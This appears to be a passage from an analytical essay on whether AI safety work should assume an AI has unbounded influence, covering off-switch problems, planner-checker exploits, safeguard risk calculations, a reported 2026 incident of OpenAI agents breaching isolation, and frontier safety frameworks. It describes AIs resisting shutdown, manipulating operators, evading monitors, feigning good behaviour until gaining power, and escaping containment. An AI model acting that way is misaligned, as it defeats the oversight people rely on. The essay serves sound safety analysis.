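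Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares physical precautions to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts, but they don't plan to let it melt just because the shell is there. Similarly, developers should keep an unfinished AI offline. If it tries to escape, they should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

One reason for this order is that an agent searching for a gap in its restrictions is much more dangerous than an accident. MIRI's dialogue describes a hypothetical program that accepts a kilobyte of data at a time, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs. If 10^100 of these make the program misbehave, trying a billion random inputs per second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program might construct one. The rarity of a flaw is therefore weak evidence that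 a restriction will hold.

The rarity of dangerous cases matters more when assessing an AI's motives than when assessing what a dangerous AI could do. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on when to assume that things will go as badly as possible, points out that training is not aimed at producing a dangerous AI. If half the AIs that training might produce were safe, developers would have about an even chance of getting a safe one. But blocking half of a dangerous AI's escape routes would achieve very little, because the AI would use one of the others.

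Nobody knows how to get an AI's motives right reliably, which is a serious drawback of putting motives first. Arbital illustrates the difficulty with an off switch. An AI that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch anything when it is off. If programmers add a wish for the switch to exist, the AI may still try to stop people from pressing it. If they make the AI want the switch pressed whenever people want to press it, the AI may try to change what people want. If they make the AI want to shut down after someone presses the switch, it may first build another machine to fetch the coffee. They could try to stop the AI from thinking about the switch, but any accurate model of its surroundings would include the switch. Arbital calls the general problem a major open one.

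### Christiano's objection

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's description of the test, Paul Christiano asked about AI systems with several parts. *Robustness to Scale*, a short essay on how well AI designs work when a system's abilities change, gives a typical example in which one part proposes plans and another looks for problems in them. If the planner becomes much more capable than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

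Christiano asked whether the test requires such a system to stay safe even if one part becomes omniscient and the others do not. He agreed that this would be a nice property but called it ambitious, and was not convinced that it mattered much. He did not expect large gaps in power to open up without the AI systems that design new ones noticing. He also anticipated a reply in the spirit of the test, that if the system fails when the gap is large enough, there is little reason to trust that the real gap will be small enough. He did not find this compelling where people can say fairly precisely how small the gap must be.

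Yudkowsky answered that a system is badly designed if it becomes unsafe when one part gets too far ahead of another. He said it should detect the gap, then hold back the stronger part or suspend itself. He also asked Christiano what would make the system safe if the gap appeared. Another reader replied that Christiano seemed to be calling this situation unlikely rather than safe.

Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and a hostile planner keeps submitting different harmful plans until one gets through. The planner has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and is almost certain to succeed within 100,000. Developers who know these figures can say that 100 attempts is tolerable and 100,000 is not, which is the sort of precision Christiano had in mind. If they also have good reason to expect that the planner will never make more than 100 attempts,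 they may decide that no further safeguards are needed.

Yudkowsky would have the system count the attempts and stop at 100. This helps because the developers no longer have to predict how many attempts the planner will make, but they still need the same estimate of the checker's reliability to choose the limit. The limit would also fail against a hostile, omniscient planner, which would know which plan the checker would miss and would need only one attempt. Yudkowsky's answer therefore makes the system safe over a wider range of gaps, but not over an unlimited gap unless the planner's motives are also safe.

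*Robustness to Scale* allows for Christiano's approach. It recommends designs that stay safe however capable they become, but says that these are very difficult to find. Developers may have to depend on systems without this property and take care not to make them too capable.

### What cryptographers leave bounded

Cryptographers looking for a way to communicate privately also assumed the worst, that an eavesdropper could read every message. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* considers the hypothetical objection that this is unrealistically pessimistic, since usually nobody is listening. Cryptographers can agree and still keep the assumption, because a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one. And if no method works, they will have learned that people must protect their messages in some other way.

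Some cryptographic methods remain secure even if the adversary has unlimited computing power. Suppose a bank wants to split the combination of a safe, a number from 0 to 99, between two employees. The combination is 38. The bank gives Alice a random number from 0 to 99, say 71, and gives Bob 67. Adding the two gives 138, and dropping the hundreds leaves 38. Someone who steals only Alice's number learns nothing about the combination, however much computing power they have, because every number from 0 to 99 is still equally likely.

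Someone who steals both numbers needs only simple addition. The scheme's security therefore depends entirely on a limit on access, and a clever thief may find ways around that limit that involve no mathematics. As Arbital notes, security professionals know that the best way to get a password is often to call someone and pretend to be the IT department.

If the bank assumed that the thief could always see both numbers, no way of dividing the combination would be secure, and the most careful scheme would be no safer than writing the combination on the door. A worst-case assumption is useful to a designer only if some designs survive it and others do not, so it must place at least one limit on the adversary.

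Security experts try to assume as few limits on an attacker as they can. In MIRI's dialogue, an ordinary programmer protects a file of passwords by hiding it, which works only while nobody can read the file. An expert replaces each password with a *hash*, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The computer can still check a password by hashing it and comparing the result with the stored hash, but a thief who reads the file cannot use its contents to log in. The expert no longer needs to assume that the file is unreadable, but still assumes that the thief cannot reverse the hash or see the password while someone is typing it.

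Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a mathematical result that shows how an unrestricted worst case can prove too much. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program is safe. For example, an AI might run another program and start hurting people if that program ever finishes. To judge whether this AI is safe, the algorithm would have to determine whether the other program finishes, and computer scientists have long known that no algorithm can do this in every case.

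But the same reasoning applies to calculators. Someone could write a program that does arithmetic correctly only if some other program finishes, so no algorithm can identify every reliable calculator either. Engineers build reliable calculators anyway, because they only have to check the one they are building. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the behaviour of highly intelligent systems may be impossible to predict, but they give a separate argument for this.

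A comparable assumption about AI would put no limit on its intelligence or hostility, but a strict limit on what it can do. Suppose engineers have thoroughly checked two bridge designs and would accept either, and an AI can only choose between them. Even a hostile AI that knew everything could do no worse than pick the design they like less, so the engineers don't need to estimate how clever it is. But they must be right that both designs are sound and that the AI has no other way to affect anything. They also give up most of what the AI could have contributed, since it can't suggest a better design.

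### When nothing is bounded

If we instead assume that the AI can bring about any outcome, a disconnected computer is no obstacle, because the AI can create a connection. It can also make its operators agree, the monitoring software report nothing and rival AI systems fail. Safety then depends only on the AI's motives, so a laboratory that keeps the AI offline, watches it constantly and has three people approve every action is exactly as safe as one that runs the same AI on an open network with nobody watching.

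Assuming that an agent has unbounded influence is useful for examining its motives, because designers can't then excuse a dangerous goal by pointing to a safeguard. The assumption doesn't help them choose between safeguards, though, because it implies that none would work.

Omnipotence is not always the worst case, even for testing an AI's motives. *Robustness to Scale* describes an AI that predicts people's judgements and takes only the actions it predicts they would approve. With perfect knowledge, the AI would predict these judgements correctly, but a weaker version would make mistakes. If it relied on many such predictions at once, the mistakes could multiply until the AI seemed to be pursuing a random goal. It might therefore pass the omnipotence test and still cause harm while far from omnipotent.

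### A worked example

A planner who is unsure whether an AI is bounded can compare safeguards by giving each possibility a probability. Suppose a company is about to run an advanced AI that will cause a catastrophe unless something prevents it. The company can take two measures:

- Limits on the AI's access will stop it unless it is "effectively unbounded", meaning that it can get past any limits the company is able to impose. The chance of this is 20 percent.
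- Work on the AI's motives will succeed 70 percent of the time, and will then make the AI safe whatever its abilities.

With both measures in place, a catastrophe happens only if the AI is effectively unbounded and the work on its motives fails. If these two events are independent, the risk is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent. The table compares this with the other options, and with the risks planners would calculate if they were certain about the AI's abilities.

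| Measures taken | Risk if the chance of an unbounded AI is 20% | Risk seen by a planner certain it is unbounded | Risk seen by a planner certain it is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Access limits alone | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Work on motives alone | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 6% | 30% | 0% |

A planner who is certain that the AI is unbounded sees a 30 percent risk of catastrophe with or without access limits, and so has no reason to add them. If the chance that the AI is unbounded is really 20 percent, leaving out the limits makes a catastrophe five times as likely. A planner who is certain that the AI is bounded sees no risk once the limits are in place, so might skip the work on motives and then face a real risk of 20 percent.

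The first planner drops a precaution that works, even though it may seem the more cautious. Yudkowsky's two-stage method avoids this mistake by assuming a bounded AI when choosing physical precautions.

### When both measures fail together

The 6 percent figure assumes that the two failures are independent, and there are reasons to doubt this. Developers will have tested their methods for shaping motives mostly on weaker systems, and an AI clever enough to get past access limits may also be able to behave well during tests and differently afterwards. If these methods fail for 60 percent of unbounded AIs, the risk with both measures is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent, twice the earlier figure. The methods' overall failure rate would still be 30 percent if they failed for only 22.5 percent of bounded AIs, so a company that looked only at the overall rate would not notice the higher risk.

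If the work on motives failed for every unbounded AI, the risk with both measures would be 20 percent, the same as with access limits alone. But the work could also fail less often for more capable AIs, because an AI that has to predict what people would approve of may do this better as it becomes more capable. If the work failed for only 10 percent of unbounded AIs, the risk would be 2 percent.

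MIRI's dialogue describes a similar problem with encryption keys. A programmer encrypts a password file and hides the key elsewhere on the same computer, then considers encrypting that key with another, and so on up to seven keys. The extra keys add much less protection than they seem to, because someone who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

This problem is relevant to a disagreement about strategy. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe and that safety will require defence in depth, or several layers of protection. MIRI accepts that extra layers can be wise, but insists on a main defence that is supposed to work by itself. In its dialogue, an amateur applies twenty home-made codes to a message one after another, and an intern at the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency, breaks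 them all in an afternoon. The codes share a weakness because the same amateur made them all. Access limits and work on motives have less in common than those codes, so combining them should help more, but a company in a hurry could still do both badly.

An extra layer of security can even make a system weaker. In 1926 the German Enigma cipher machine gained a reflector, a part that sent each letter back through the machine's wheels a second time. This made the code more complicated, but it also prevented the machine from ever encoding a letter as itself, a weakness that codebreakers used extensively. Similarly, software that monitors an AI also gives the AI something new to attack.

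Access limits could also do harm by making a company complacent. In the worked example, the limits would still help even if the company stopped all work on motives once it had them, because the risk would be 20 percent, compared with 30 percent for work on motives alone. But if the chance of an unbounded AI were 40 percent, a company that relied on limits alone would face a 40 percent risk and would have done better to work on motives alone.

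### Estimating the chance that an agent is unbounded

The 20 percent figure is the hardest of these to justify. Nobody can count past cases, because nobody has run a superintelligence. Engineers can list the escape routes they know of and estimate the chance that each would work, but the AI might use one that is not on the list. Yudkowsky's estimate for cognitive uncontainability does not justify the figure either, because an AI might surprise its operators many times without ever getting past the limits they set.

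The number depends on the limits as well as the AI. An AI that could get past an email filter might be unable to do anything from a computer with no network connection and no visitors. A company would therefore need separate estimates for each setup and would have to revise them whenever it gave the AI a new tool. Commercial pressure makes such changes likely. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* suggests that a dangerous AI would probably not need exotic physics to escape from a disconnected computer. It could wait for its developers to connect it to the internet, which is one of the first things they would want to do to make money.

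The company can settle some questions without knowing the exact chance that the AI is unbounded. If the failures are independent, both measures together are safer than either one alone for any chance between 0 and 100 percent. At 50 percent, access limits would cut the risk from 30 percent to 15. At 95 percent, they would cut it only to 28.5, and the company might rather spend the money on something else. The best way to divide a budget depends more on the estimate. Reducing the failure rate of work on motives from 30 to 20 percent lowers the total risk by 2 percentage points if the chance of an unbounded AI is 20 percent, but by 5 points if it is 50 percent.

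Developers can misjudge an AI's affordances even when they have tested its restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents reached outside systems although the company meant to keep them isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested the isolation beforehand. Some of its staff had also seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the signs were. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have alone, so an estimate of what one agent can do may be far too low for a large group.

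The incident does not show that these agents had close to unbounded influence. They were wrong about how OpenAI was scoring them, and their efforts did nothing to improve their scores. OpenAI eventually detected them. It monitored agents' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into the outside company's systems. That conclusion is easier to reach in hindsight, but it suggests that the agents got past only the limits OpenAI had in place, not every limit it could have imposed.

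Some evidence also suggested that work on an AI's behaviour can help. A few agents refused to take part because they considered the activity unethical. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, the instructions and software from its public product could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure.

The incident therefore provides little evidence about the 20 percent in the worked example, but much stronger evidence against the premise that access limits will stop every bounded agent. If the limits stopped bounded agents only half the time, they would fail in 60 percent of all cases, and the risk with both measures would be 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent. That is three times the original figure, but well below the 30 percent that the company would face without the limits.

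## Whether the assumption misleads research and policy

An assumption can do harm even if nobody fully believes it. Critics argue that the idea of an all-powerful AI affects which futures people imagine, what they accept as evidence, which systems they study and which laws they recommend.

### Attention out of proportion to probability

In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) described his preoccupation with a "god scenario", in which an intelligence explosion suddenly produces a machine with complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put its probability at "much less than 50%". Yet it dominated his thinking, and he only nominally considered alternatives such as slow progress towards superintelligence.

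Much of the scenario's appeal to Wulfsohn had little to do with evidence. He liked science fiction, his self-esteem depended partly on his intelligence, and he had first read about the idea in a very engaging blog post. The scenario lost its appeal after he began studying AI safety as a global public good, which made him think about other futures in detail. He then noticed that he wanted those futures to be more likely, partly because he thought he could contribute more to them. His preferences could therefore have biased him for or against the scenario.

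An improbable outcome can deserve a lot of attention if the stakes are high. But Wulfsohn had not decided how much attention the scenario deserved. The scenario shaped the ideas he came up with, even though he could set it aside when asked for a probability. He added that he had no basis for concluding that it had led the effective altruism community, which includes many people worried about AI, to make bad decisions. Enthusiasm for the scenario had also drawn people, including him, into useful work.

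A reader commented beneath the essay that most people working on existential risk from AI did not believe an extreme version of the scenario, and that many people on the edges of the field did not realise this. The reader said that those who did believe it were mostly associated with MIRI, though not everyone there agreed. Another reader had focused "almost exclusively" on the scenario for quite a while, probably because of Yudkowsky's writings. An essay and a few comments from 2018 cannot show how common the habit was, or is now. But if newcomers are more prone to it than specialists, it could affect policy, because most politicians and voters are newcomers to the subject.

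### Claims that no evidence could count against

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", and argued that nobody can prove or disprove these visions of the future, only judge how plausible they are. They searched only for journal articles, so their sample leaves out Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. But their complaint applies especially well to that literature's claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent will always find a way.

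Suppose a company tests whether an AI can escape from a sealed network. An escape would support the assumption that advanced AI agents have unbounded influence. If the AI fails, a defender of the assumption can answer that a smarter AI would have succeeded, or that this one was waiting for a better moment. Either answer might be true, but the failure still has to count as some evidence against the assumption.

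Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that future AI systems will get past any limits people can impose. She gives the present system a 30 percent chance of escaping in a test if that is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. An escape would raise her estimate to 60 percent, so a test with no escape must lower it to about 47 percent. If she leaves it at 50, she is counting escapes as evidence but ignoring tests without one. The drop is small because testing a weak system reveals little about a strong one. Ten independent tests with no escape would lower her estimate to about 21 percent, although tests of similar systems are rarely independent.

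An engineer can assume unbounded influence as a worst case without evidence that it is true, but cannot then present it as a forecast. Sceptics can protect their views from evidence too. When Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people. But they did make testable predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor do not count nuclear war as speculative, because observations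 are unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid AI progress, rejects this distinction. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of their estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and unknown facts such as a leader's plans could change those estimates sharply. The group also compares dismissing speculative risks to doubting, in early March 2020, that the new coronavirus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. People who waited for proof of that spread had little time left to prepare.

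This is a good argument against treating uncertainty as safety. Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite do that, since they want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty. The comparison is also imperfect, because people in March 2020 could extrapolate from the number of COVID cases. Researchers have similar trends for AI capabilities, but not for how much influence those capabilities bring.

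### Weaker, slower and more numerous systems

A third complaint is that the focus on all-powerful agents draws too much attention away from systems that do harm without much power. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software from the company Epic that was meant to predict which hospital patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on what doctors had already worked out. A careful check of the data could have revealed this fault, but studying the strategies of a superintelligence would not have.

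Wulfsohn came to worry most about a future in which several world powers gain advanced AI at about the same time and keep control of it. In that future, existing institutions would survive, along with problems such as the lack of a body that can enforce rules on all countries. Someone who assumes that a single AI will control everything has no reason to ask, as one reader did, whether those institutions would hold up if everyone suddenly had a superintelligent assistant that did what its owner wanted.

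The reader who defended the field answered that most credible alternatives also carry a large existential risk and call for similar solutions. This is partly right. Better ways to check an AI's aims would help whether powerful AI arrives suddenly or gradually, as one system or a thousand. But these checks would not help two governments enforce a treaty or a hospital test its software.

It is harder to show that the assumption has diverted effort. Bareis and colleagues report critics' complaints that talk of uncontrollable AI takes resources from problems such as the power of large technology companies. They also discuss SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Neither example shows that the money and attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. The bill would have required safety testing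 and made companies legally liable, and neither measure depends on AI having unlimited influence.

The AI Futures Project disputes the idea that people will adopt AI slowly. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals that buy specialised software after long meetings. But one study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. If adoption is that fast, fairly weak systems already influence important choices, which is another reason to study them.

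### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the two pictures of AI call for conflicting policies. A government that fears an uncontrollable superintelligence may want only a few groups to have powerful AI, so that it can watch them. A government that fears people will use AI for crime, repression or exploitation may want to prevent that concentration of power. *Nonproliferation* means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls on chips or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Resilience* means making society better able to prevent and recover from harm, wherever it comes from.

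"AI as Normal Technology" argues for resilience over nonproliferation, on the grounds that nonproliferation is unlikely to last. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so governments would have to impose ever stricter controls to maintain it. Limiting the number of models would also mean that one flaw could affect many services at once, as happened when computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s. If someone stole a restricted model, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences.

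Resilience includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks, which would help under almost any view of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that other measures they favour, such as releasing open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue those measures cautiously and prepare to change course.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's economic effects but not their view of its dangers. He argued that AI develops abilities its makers do not foresee, and that this could justify a government in stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They pointed out that nuclear weapons need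 enriched uranium, but AI has no physical bottleneck that is as hard to get around. Since publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months.

A delay of a few months could still be valuable. Three months would protect hospitals that need two months to repair a flaw in their software, but not hospitals that need a year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early access for defenders can help. They also concede that resilience requires many agencies and companies to act together, and that the US government has done little of this so far.

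The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and similar controls are useful while AI is near the human level, because they buy time to find better solutions. It doubts that they will keep working, and cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, in which case nothing will. Ordinary computer security relies on the assumptions that you know which programs are on your side, that your enemies have limited resources and that the legal system will survive the attack. A hostile superintelligence might violate all of these assumptions. Spy agencies also check that their own staff are loyal, and the group wants AI developers to give similar priority to their systems' aims.

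The joke exaggerates what Mossad can do. In 1997 Jordan captured two Mossad agents after they poisoned the Hamas leader Khaled Mashal, and Israel had to hand over the antidote. But the group's argument allows for an adversary that sometimes fails. It requires only that AI become capable enough to defeat the defences Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. They consider this unlikely because people will have AI tools too.

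If an AI's influence were literally unbounded, neither better-defended hospitals nor a licensing rule would stop it, so the assumption supports neither policy. Limiting the number of developers can still make sense because it lowers the chance that any of them builds a hostile AI. If each developer had an independent 5 percent chance of building one, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14 percent with three developers and 64 percent with twenty.

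### The case for assuming too much

The strongest reason to keep the assumption is that safety methods that work on weak systems may fail on more capable ones without anyone noticing. If an AI learns to evade a monitor, the monitor raises no alarm, just as when the AI is behaving well.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try out a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. These trials should catch systems that misunderstand what people want. They might not catch one that understands the test and behaves well until it has more power, and its good record would encourage people to give it that power. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that progress in AI also makes deception easier to detect, and that developers can examine a system's internal workings. Nobody knows whether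 detection will improve faster than deception, and developers who wait to see may find out too late.

Overestimating AI's influence and underestimating it may also do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a precaution does 1 unit of harm to society and would prevent a catastrophe that does 100. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 percent. If it would work only half the time, the chance would have to be above 2 percent. Someone could therefore think it very unlikely that AI will gain overwhelming influence and still want to prepare for it.

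This reasoning is less decisive than it looks, because people disagree about the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of AI risk aren't based on similar past events or a precise model, and often differ by orders of magnitude. If they range from 0.1 to 10 percent, we can't tell whether the risk exceeds a threshold of 1 percent. The precaution might also do far more than 1 unit of harm. If strict licensing gave two companies lasting control over a technology that everyone needs, and this did 20 units of harm, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 20 percent to justify it. The difference in harms therefore provides much better support for precautions that do little harm, or are useful anyway, than for drastic ones.

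### Measuring the influence an argument needs

The main alternative is to state how much influence an argument requires, then measure whether AI systems have it. For example, the argument that AI could help a small group make a biological weapon requires a system that gives good technical advice, but not one that can persuade anyone of anything or outwit every government.

AI companies already do something similar. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

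Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) is built around *critical capability levels*. For each kind of severe harm, the company identifies the main ways a model could foreseeably cause it, then sets the level at the minimum capabilities the model would need.

| Area | A model reaches the threshold if it ... | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
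| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Faster AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automated AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | 4 |

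Higher security levels make a model harder to steal. In its framework, Google DeepMind recommends the highest level for models that can automate AI research, because they could quickly lead to models far more powerful than the other thresholds describe. The framework covers the possibility of an intelligence explosion without assuming that one will happen. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it.

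Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the manipulation threshold that September, and the company still calls it exploratory. A model could reach it without being able to persuade everyone, or even most people. Google DeepMind (2026) described measuring how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries to. Google also assessed Gemini 4 Argon against this threshold.

The manipulation threshold concerns people who misuse a model to manipulate others. An AI that manipulated its own operators would fit better under a separate level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when the company "cannot rule out" that, without extra safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. This is a limited form of worst-case reasoning, because the company has to act before anyone has shown the danger is real.

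Such thresholds leave a lot to judgement. The framework puts no number on "severe" harm, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments are partly subjective. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises its limited accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind can also judge a release acceptable partly because a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. That may be reasonable for one company, but if every company does this, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

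Anthropic has had trouble with thresholds as well. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy in February, it said it had learned about the old one's benefits and shortcomings. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than the company expected. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on 8 July and provides for risk reports and external review. Outside reviewers could help when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, if they see enough of the evidence.

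### One argument at three levels of influence

According to a common argument, an AI with aims that its developer would reject will escape the developer's control, survive every attempt to stop it and take lasting control of humanity. How much of this is plausible depends on whether the AI and all its copies together have as much influence as a skilled person, as much as the best human organisation, or more than any human organisation.

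If the AI had as much influence as a skilled person, it would resemble a disloyal employee. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years before his arrest in 2001. An AI at this level could therefore do grave damage, and its developer should limit its access and check its work. But organisations know a lot about containing disloyal employees, none of whom has taken over the world. If the AI escaped, the authorities could pursue it as they pursue criminals, although its ability to copy itself would make it harder to catch.

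An AI with the influence of the best human organisation could defeat much stronger defences. The computer worm Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010, although the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. Disconnecting a computer from the internet would therefore no longer reliably protect it. But Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued to enrich uranium. Such an AI would also face opponents that could recover and fight back, including states with armies and their own AI systems. It might cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, but it could probably take lasting control only if its opponents failed to cooperate or gave it power themselves.

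If an AI had more influence than any human organisation, developers would have no past cases to guide them. They could not assume that safeguards designed against people would hold, and a takeover would be a serious possibility. Their best protection would be to get the AI's aims right or not to build it. Even so, the AI could not bring about every outcome, and some strict limits might still work, such as allowing it only to choose between two designs that engineers have already checked.

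| Conclusion | Skilled person | Best human organisation | Beyond any organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI could do serious harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developers should check its aims and limit its access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary security will probably contain it | Often | No | No |
| It could take lasting control of humanity | No | Only if its opponents fail badly | Possibly |
| No safeguard could work | No | No | Does not follow |

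One can argue, without assuming unbounded influence, that developers should check an AI's aims and limit its access. But the claim that its aims are almost the only protection requires an AI at the highest level. A case for halting development might need only the middle level, if a catastrophe short of takeover were likely enough.

Real systems do not fit neatly into one column, because their abilities are uneven. For example, AI has outperformed champion debaters in short text conversations, but this does not mean it could run an intelligence agency. The number of copies matters too, as the OpenAI incident of July 2026 showed. A developer might correctly judge that one agent has the influence of a skilled person, then run a thousand copies whose combined influence is closer to that of an organisation. Google DeepMind reassesses later versions of a released model mainly when their capabilities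 have increased, so it could miss an increase in influence that comes from running more copies.
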